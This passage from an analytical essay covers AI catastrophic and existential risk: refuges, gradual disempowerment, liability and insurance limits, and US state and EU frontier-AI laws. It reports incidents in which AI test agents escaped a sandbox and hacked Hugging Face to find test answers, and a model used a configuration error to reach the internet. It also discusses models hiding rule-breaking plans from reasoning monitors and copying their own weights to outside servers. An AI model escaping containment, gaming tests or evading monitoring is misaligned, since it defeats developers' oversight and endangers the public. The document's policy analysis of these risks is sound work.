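AI takeover poses a different problem for refuges, because the AI systems might look for survivors. Beckstead classes runaway AI as an "overkill" scenario, in which a powerful hostile force could easily kill anyone left. Linch, a forum contributor who worked on plans for refuges, claims that refuges are unusually effective only against "non-agentic" dangers, which don't pursue people.

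Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an adversary who wants to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans for surviving and defeat them in advance. A publicly funded refuge has builders, suppliers and accounts, and an AI system capable of taking over the world could probably use them to find it. Yet Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest that permanently staffed underground refuges might help against deliberate attackers. That is plausible against a doomsday cult with one pathogen and limited means, but much less plausible against a superintelligence.

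Hiding successfully in a refuge might not be enough. If the AI systems stayed in control, the refuge would only have replaced extinction with permanent powerlessness. It could do more good if the takeover failed, for example if an AI system released a pathogen but people then shut the system down. The survivors could then come out without being hunted.

### Permanent loss without mass death

The formula p = c × g × e covers only extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say other existential risks are outside their scope. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might kill comparatively few people and so never count as a global catastrophe. Most of the seven measures in the table are of little use against such outcomes, and some could do harm.

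AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. Alignment research might help the plotters by making the systems more obedient. Preventing such a coup requires other precautions, such as training military systems to refuse illegal orders, having several independent people approve their use, and letting outside auditors check whether a developer has given a model secret loyalties.

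*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives AI-enhanced surveillance as an example of a safeguard that can reduce one risk while increasing another. It could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime identify its opponents. Judging it only by deaths prevented would capture the benefit and miss much of the danger. To account for both, the paper describes existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside threat, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is how far the two come into contact. Weak courts, for example, are a vulnerability whether the hazard is an AI system or a general seeking power.

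The loss of control may also come about without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors begin from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI systems become better and cheaper at these roles, that dependence weakens:

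1. Companies that replace workers with AI outcompete those that don't, and a shrinking share of income goes to wages.
2. Governments come to rely on taxing AI-driven businesses, so they have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy or content.
3. AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and discuss, which makes it harder for the public to recognize the problem or agree on a remedy.
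4. Each change reinforces the others, because wealth influences politics, and both influence culture.

People could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked, because owners who asked their systems to slow down could lose out to competitors. Kulveit and co-authors therefore think aligning individual systems may not be enough. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI in important decisions, and strengthening the institutions through which people exert control.

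People who own shares in AI companies and can still vote would not lose their influence just because they lost their jobs, and AI advisers might help them defend their interests better than they can now. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they apply less to people who own nothing or whose governments already ignore elections. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk from sudden loss of control, which seems sensible because the precautions against them overlap so little.

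One reply to the worry about death counts is that these outcomes would also harm people alive today, so governments already have ordinary political reasons to prevent them. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would make everyone's remaining life 10% worse. A person with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of four years. Reducing the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth 13.2 million years of healthy life to Americans alone, or $1.32 trillion at $100,000 a year, before discounting. A government that counts freedom and well-being as well as deaths could find that worth paying for even if it ignored the distant future.

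This reply is more convincing for a brutal dictatorship than for a future in which the present generation would be comfortable. If AI made people much richer while they gradually lost influence, voters might approve of every step, and most of the harm would fall on their descendants. The reply also gives no reason to care whether the loss is *permanent*. Someone who counts only people now alive would find a dictatorship that lasts 100 years about as bad as one that never ends. A longtermist thinks the second is vastly worse, and would sacrifice much more for term limits, independent courts or anything else that kept the loss reversible.

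Timing also matters because democratic politics can correct a loss of influence only while people still have enough influence to demand a correction. If a government waits until voters feel the harm, their votes may no longer count for much.

### Resilience or restriction

The danger of concentrated power is also relevant to preventing the other disasters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prioritize resilience over restricting who can develop or obtain powerful AI. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly familiar means.

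Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restriction partly because they think it won't last. The knowledge needed to build AI models spreads and the cost of a given level of ability falls, so a policy that depends on keeping models from people who would misuse them fails once one of those people gets a model. Restriction also leaves a few companies in charge of models that everyone depends on, so a flaw in one model could affect hospitals, banks and power stations at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences against the attacks themselves, with better email filters against fraud, faster repair of software flaws and stronger protection against pandemics. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and wherever the model came from.

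This argument is strong when a disaster leaves people able to respond. It is weaker for the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which the first AI system able to defeat humanity does so and nobody gets a second attempt at making such a system safe. They compare this task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. A society becomes resilient largely by recovering from failures, so resilience offers little protection against one that prevents recovery.

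The three-layer model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of starting, a 90% chance of then becoming global, and a 90% chance of then causing extinction. The risk of extinction is 8.1%. If better defences cut the chance of it becoming global from 90% to 80%, the risk falls only to 7.2%. Restrictions that halved the chance of an attempt would reduce the risk to 4.05%. For an AI-assisted pandemic, where the later probabilities are much lower, better defences could easily be more cost-effective than restrictions.

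Restriction can also do harm if it helps someone seize power. Suppose it halves the chance of a takeover attempt but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points. For a longtermist who thinks such a dictatorship is as bad as extinction, the restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of an attempt was originally above about 5%. For someone who counts only living people and thinks the dictatorship is a tenth as bad as extinction, the threshold is about 0.5%.

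So the longtermist can be more reluctant to restrict AI than someone who counts only the living. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, which in this example implies a 3.7% chance of an attempt. That is high enough to justify restriction for someone who counts only the living, but too low for the longtermist. If restriction raised the risk of dictatorship by one percentage point instead of two, the longtermist's threshold would fall to about 2.5% and both would support restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to base policy on them, and warn that drastic restrictions could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

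People who favour resilience and people who fear a takeover disagree much less about particular measures. DNA screening, respirators and secure power grids fit easily into a policy of resilience, and people who fear a takeover have no reason to oppose them. The two sides disagree most about publishing model weights. Publication lets many independent people study a model and build defences with it, and it prevents a few companies from controlling access. But it can't be undone, which outweighs these benefits for someone who expects one irreversible failure.

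## Learning, liability and insurance when harm cannot be undone

Societies usually make dangerous technologies safer after something has gone wrong. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and two years later seafaring nations agreed on a treaty that required a lifeboat place for everyone on board. A government that restricted AI only after a disaster had killed a tenth of humanity would be acting very late, but it could still prevent the next disaster, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to do so. This is the best practical reason to treat the two risks differently, and it doesn't depend on how much anyone values future generations.

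### No second attempt

Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper that people learned to manage wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these harms happened many times and left survivors who could adapt. He called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for existential risks. Governments would have to anticipate a new kind of threat and pay to prevent it before anyone had seen it. He suspected they would find this hard, because people have never witnessed such a disaster and their fear is probably out of proportion to the danger.

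Ord sets an even more demanding standard in *The Precipice*. He writes that because there are no second chances, humanity needs institutions that ensure it never suffers an existential catastrophe. To have an even chance of lasting another thousand centuries, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about 0.07% a century. Ord estimates the risk from AI alone over the next hundred years at 10%, more than 100 times that limit.

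Acting on foresight can also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom concedes that few institutions can get their precautions right the first time, and that clumsy attempts could easily backfire. Governments might increase the risk by using speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. A regulator who waits for accidents at least has some evidence about which precautions work.

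The argument also covers catastrophes that people survive but can't reverse. People under a permanent dictatorship might know exactly which mistake led to it and still be unable to correct it. Survivors of a pandemic that killed 5 billion people could act on what they had learned, but no reasonable government would choose to learn from a disaster that large.

### The worth of keeping a choice open

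Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". Suppose a government can allow a new AI technology now or in ten years. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 per decade of use. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and does a net harm of 60 per decade instead. By the end of the first decade, everyone will know which it is.

Suppose first that the government can stop the harm by withdrawing the technology. If it allows the technology now, it has a 90% chance of gaining 20 over two decades and a 10% chance of losing 60 in the first decade and nothing after that. The expected value is

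0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12

If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first decade. In the second, it allows the technology only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The government should go ahead and learn from experience.

Now suppose the harm, once started, continues through both decades whatever anyone does. The chance of danger and the harm per decade are the same as before, but allowing the technology now is worth only

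0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 6

Waiting is still worth 9, so the government should wait. Allowing the technology now is worth 6 and banning it forever is worth 0, so an analyst who compared only those two choices would have approved it. The option to decide later is worth 3, the difference between waiting and allowing the technology now.

This result depends on learning something during the wait, and a pause in which nobody studied the danger would have no option value. If ten years of research failed to show whether the technology is safe, the government would face the same gamble with only one decade of benefit left, worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3. In this example, waiting is better only if the research has more than an even chance of answering that question.

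Bostrom applies the idea to ignorance about values. We may be badly wrong about what makes a future good, so he sees great value in preserving people's ability to find out and change course. Someone unsure whether the loss ratio k is 1 or a million could accept this argument without choosing a figure. A society that survives can decide later that it worried too much about extinction. But the argument assumes that later generations will be free to choose and wise enough to choose well, so it gives little reason to value survival under a permanent dictatorship.

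Keeping options open sometimes requires moving forward, because a very long delay to AI could leave humanity exposed to other dangers for too long. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If the rocket burned just enough fuel to hover, it would stay up longer but eventually crash, while burning fuel faster could take it safely into space.

### What a clean record is worth

Humanity has survived every danger so far, but that may be less reassuring than it seems. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes from how often they have happened. *Anthropic shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that historical frequencies understate the risk of events large enough to kill everyone, because such an event would leave no one to find it later.

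Catastrophes with survivors leave no such gap in the historical record. If a plague had killed half of humanity in 1700, historians would know about it. If the argument is right, history is a less biased guide to the risk of global catastrophe than to the risk of extinction, which would be another reason to assess the two separately.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk. Those who think it does compare it to survivorship bias, as when an investor judges a strategy by looking only at funds that haven't gone bust. An invented example suggests one way the comparison could fail. Suppose our world is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% risk of extinction per century, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. After ten centuries, a safe world has about a 90% chance of still containing people, and a dangerous one about 0.1%.

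People in either world would find no extinction in their records, so the records alone don't seem to show which world they live in. They also know that they are alive, which was over 900 times as likely if their world was safe. The dispute is about whether they may count their survival as evidence, given that they could never have observed the opposite. Counting it seems reasonable. A patient who wakes up after surgery could not have noticed dying, but she can still infer that the operation probably wasn't very dangerous.

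Even if Thomas is right, survival so far is weak evidence about AI because the record is so short. Humanity has survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 0.15% a century, humanity would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and even if the risk of full-scale nuclear war were 1% a year, they would have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for that long. For AI systems that can act on their own for hours at a time, the record covers only a few years, and each new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could, so it may pose what Bostrom calls threats "we have no track record of surviving".

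Near-misses provide some of the missing evidence. Ord describes how American warships tried to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to fire it on the flotilla's other three submarines. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. Ord acknowledges that the captain might not have fired the torpedo anyway. Even so, someone who estimated the risk of nuclear war only by counting past nuclear wars would leave out this incident.

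### Where liability and insurance run out

Governments could also rely on the threat of lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend a dollar on safety whenever that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

Liability gives a company an incentive to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million a life, paying for about 85,000 deaths would use up the full value of a $1 trillion company.

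| Deaths | Harm at $11.8 million a life | Share that a $1 trillion company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $11.8 billion | 100% |
| 85,000 | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 1 million | $11.8 trillion | 8.5% |
| 5 billion | $59,000 trillion | 0.0017% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | $94,400 trillion | 0.0011%, with nobody left to sue |

The real limit is lower because much of a company's market value is expected future profit, and a disaster would destroy much of that. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would be enough to pay for about 6,900 deaths.

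The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, points out that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. Suppose a trillion-dollar company runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing 5 billion people and could halve that risk for $2 billion. Doing so would save 2.5 million lives on average, worth $29.5 trillion, but it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $500 million, so on purely financial grounds the company wouldn't spend the money. Its executives would also be risking their own lives, but they might take the risk anyway if they thought a competitor would.

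This is a good reason for governments to regulate large AI risks in advance instead of leaving them to the courts, but not much of a reason to single out extinction. Lawsuits threaten the company with the same loss whether its system kills a million people, 5 billion or everyone, and statutory fines have the same limit. A trillion-dollar company would reach that limit at about 85,000 deaths, far below any threshold researchers use for a global catastrophe.

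Insurance could raise the limit somewhat, because an insurer collects premiums from many clients and can pay out more than most of them could alone. Insurers also have a reason to check on their clients. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors before selling a policy, which amounts to an audit. But the largest sums on offer are small. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, enough for four deaths. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

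Insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude bodily injury and property damage, two of the main harms in any physical disaster. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned its investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

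The market for AI insurance may grow, as the market for cyber insurance did after insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies. But an insurer can pay only if most of its clients don't claim at the same time, and a global catastrophe would hit nearly all of them together. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses that insurers can't. At about $12 million per death, a whole year of US output, about $31 trillion, would cover only about 2.6 million deaths. And unless AI companies paid for the government's guarantee in proportion to their risk, it would shift losses to taxpayers and give the companies less reason to be careful.

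### Making companies pay for near-misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for part of the catastrophic risk. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to ordinary compensation, and he would have them do so when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been far worse. His larger scheme, outlined in Harvard College's (2026) notice for a talk he gave, also includes strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it wasn't careless, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

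As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A simplified version of the calculation is

punitive damages per near-miss = (chance of disaster × harm) ÷ chance of a near-miss

Suppose releasing a model carries a one in a million chance of killing 1 million people. That is one death on average, or a loss of $11.8 million if a life is valued at that amount. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, a court should add $1.18 billion to the compensation when one happens. The company then expects to pay 1% of $1.18 billion, or $11.8 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk.

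A large developer could afford that. But if the one in a million chance is of extinction, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths, or $94.4 billion, and the punitive damages come to $9.4 trillion. A trillion-dollar company could pay in full only if the chance of a near-miss were at least 9.4%. For a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, that chance would have to be at least 5.9%. If the court also counted future generations, and doing so made extinction just 11 times as bad, the company couldn't pay in full even if a near-miss were certain. The proposal would extend deterrence well beyond 85,000 deaths, but for the largest risks it depends on near-misses being frequent.

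In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks if smaller incidents are unlikely to come first. If an AI system behaved well until it could take over, courts would have no earlier case to hear. He also thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold a company liable for the harm that follows when its progress pushes competitors to be less careful.

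Another problem is that companies might prevent the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. If a chatbot leaks customer records, for example, fixing the leak probably does little to prevent an AI takeover, so the court should award little or nothing in punitive damages. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, the measures that prevent another escape might well reduce both risks, so the court should award much more. Weil hopes that technical safety researchers can help estimate how much the same measures would reduce both risks.

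The estimates would be hard to defend in court. In the example, if one side's expert put the chance of disaster at one in a million and the other's at one in a billion, the punitive damages could be $1.18 billion or $1.18 million. US constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful. On that standard, a near-miss that did $10 million of damage could rarely bring more than about $90 million in punitive damages.

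Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem: developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His argument is convincing for harms a company can pay for and for larger harms that come with warnings, but for a takeover without warning, his concessions support regulating in advance.

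### What the 2026 incidents taught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. The breach was a nearly ideal warning because it did limited damage and gave OpenAI a strong reason to find out what had gone wrong.

OpenAI learned a good deal about its own procedures. It acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that its employees struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to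 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In response to the breach, OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the company isolated its systems more tightly and expanded its automated monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Employees are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show in that time that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

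Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said all this was meant to prevent "something like Hugging Face from happening again". This is the reactive approach that Bostrom described, and it worked only in part. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on October 1.

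Later that month, Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay a few weeks later is a better example of foresight. Dario Amodei, who had already called for a slowdown, announced at the end of November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay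 in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the decision followed months of incidents that, as Ortutay notes, had increased pressure on AI companies to slow down, so it is weak evidence that a company would slow down before any warning signs appeared.

These incidents revealed weak test environments and overloaded employees, both problems that companies can fix. They are much poorer evidence about how more capable systems will behave. One of OpenAI's main remedies is to monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Reuters, company officials admit there are open questions about how well this works, and early research suggests that a model may plan to break rules without revealing it in this reasoning.

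This could mislead a developer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is secretly working against its developer, and that monitoring has a 90% chance of catching such a system within a year. After a year without alerts, the chance that the system is working against its developer falls to about 1%. But if a more capable system had a 90% chance of evading the monitoring, the same year without alerts would lower the chance only to about 9%. A developer who still trusted the old detection rate would be badly overconfident, and another year without alerts would increase that confidence.

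Small incidents are more useful for preventing an AI-assisted pandemic than an AI takeover. A small outbreak tests much of the same wastewater monitoring, protective equipment and vaccine production that a large one would require, and a failed attempt to make a pathogen can show investigators which safeguards the culprits got around. Officials can therefore revise many pandemic rules as evidence comes in, but they have to impose some takeover rules before any accident has shown that they are necessary. If those rules work, officials may never be able to prove that they were needed.

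## Where laws, company policies and public appeals draw the line

Several governments now have rules for advanced AI that apply before any disaster happens. In California, New York and Illinois, a risk counts as "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, about a hundred-millionth of the 5 billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition. None of the three states has a separate category for extinction. An AI system able to kill everyone could also kill 51 people, so supporters of a low threshold can argue that no separate category is needed. But a rule written for 51 deaths may not deal well with extinction.

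### Three state laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

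- give someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of the law set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also doesn't count dangerous information that is already publicly available, or lawful activity by the federal government, as a source of catastrophic risk.

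Most of the duties in California's law fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that this covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens someone's life, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

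The original New York State Senate bill for the RAISE Act required large developers to have safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that stricter duty with disclosure rules much like California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now define catastrophic risk identically, and the amendment cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

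Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's law, unlike the other two, requires yearly independent audits. It also takes effect in January 2027. Under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same maximum fines as New York, and a company can be fined for skipping its audit.

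### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

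A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the features that can make a risk systemic. That feature comes closer than anything in the state laws to the distinction between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe.

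| Rule | Harm that counts | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |

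### What the companies promise

The state laws let each company decide which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them, so the companies' own policies matter a great deal. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold is much higher than the one in the state laws, but still far below a global catastrophe.

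OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI says it will release such a model only with adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well. Safeguards at that stage make sense for dangers that could arise before release.

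Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups make new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number of deaths.

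| Company | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known biological or chemical threats | Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones |
| Anthropic | CB-1: helps people with basic training | CB-2: helps capable groups cause damage far beyond past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind | One level for both, set by the extra harm expected | Same level |

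The upper levels come closest to separating survivable disasters from extinction, but they don't fully separate them. A new pathogen could kill far more people than COVID-19 and still leave billions alive. A company that used the same safeguards for every model above the threshold would treat that pathogen the same as one that killed everyone.

To decide which dangers to track closely, OpenAI's framework considers whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", along with whether it is plausible, measurable, severe and new. But it lists a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a topic for further research, without giving it High and Critical levels. It does give those levels to AI self-improvement, which could also contribute to a loss of control.

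These promises now have some legal force, because in all three states a company can be fined for breaking its own published plan. But the company can also change the plan. California's law gives it 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and its reasons. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model at its highest danger level without outside approval, and a competitor is about to overtake it. The company could remove the promise, give the competition as its reason and release the model, probably without breaking any of the disclosure rules. A company that had promised less from the start could release such a model without having to give a reason.

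### Whether a low threshold catches extinction

The first argument for the low threshold is that any incident that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people. A company that assesses every risk above the threshold must therefore consider extinction too, if it would happen in one of the three ways on California's list.

The threshold also works well in practice for biological weapons. A model that could help design a pathogen able to kill billions would probably also do well on tests of simpler laboratory work, so the same tests give warning of both dangers. Legislators can require any of this without agreeing on whether AI could cause extinction. California's law names loss of control as one of the dangers but doesn't mention extinction.

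The usual objection to a low threshold, that it produces so many warnings that officials will miss the most serious ones, seems minor for now. If five to eight companies each send California four summaries of internal risks a year, officials will have 20 to 32 to read.

A more serious problem is that a single threshold gives no guidance on which harms above it to prioritize. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One cuts the chance of an accident that kills 60 people from 5% to 4%. The other cuts the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the developer only wants to stay below the threshold, the accident safeguard is 20 times as effective, because it cuts the chance of crossing it by 1 percentage point instead of 0.05. But it saves only 0.6 lives on average, compared with 4 million for the extinction safeguard.

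Even someone who cares only about people now alive should choose the extinction safeguard by an enormous margin. The state laws let a company make that choice, since they allow it to set several levels of danger, but they don't require it to give more weight to larger disasters.

The word "material" adds to the uncertainty. A one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, but a company might sincerely consider such a small chance immaterial and leave it out of its assessment. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. There is no agreed way to estimate such small chances, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that the company had been unreasonable.

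The claim that a low threshold also catches extinction risks is right about detection but only partly right about prevention. Even after a test detects a risk, someone has to decide how much safer the model must be if the worst outcome is extinction, and the state laws leave that decision to the developer.

### Fines that stay the same as the harm grows

California's legislature found in SB 53 that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's law includes nearly the same words. But neither state turned this idea into a duty with penalties to match.

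If a developer breaks its own plan and its model then helps someone kill people, the maximum fine for that violation is $1 million, whether 51 people die or 5 billion. That is about $20,000 per death in the first case and a fiftieth of a cent in the second. Courts could count several violations, and the victims could still sue under other laws, but liability would reach its limit long before the harm became a global catastrophe.

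The maximum European fine grows with the size of the company. It is €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in annual sales, while California's $1 million maximum would be about 0.002% of annual sales for a company with $50 billion. The European fine is therefore a much stronger reason to follow the rules. But it is also capped, and €1.5 billion equals the value of fewer than 200 lives at the US Department of Transportation's figure.

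Larger fines would help with ordinary violations. The largest risks call for rules that stop companies from building or releasing systems that are too dangerous, but the state laws mostly require companies to describe their decisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

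Officials with the power to block models would need a standard for what counts as unsafe. If they reused the threshold of 50 deaths, they might block many models for a small risk of a limited accident, or allow one with a small risk of extinction because its total chance of crossing the threshold was low.

### Loss of control that hurts nobody at first

The rules on reporting incidents have a different gap. Suppose a model copies its own weights to a rented server in another country and then does nothing harmful for a year. For anyone worried about an AI takeover, this would be one of the most important warnings imaginable. California requires a report only if the case fits one of four descriptions:

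1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

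The copied model has hurt nobody, so only the last description could apply. If it used an unlocked connection and never deceived anyone, the developer might have no duty to report it as an incident. New York and the Illinois bill use the same four descriptions.

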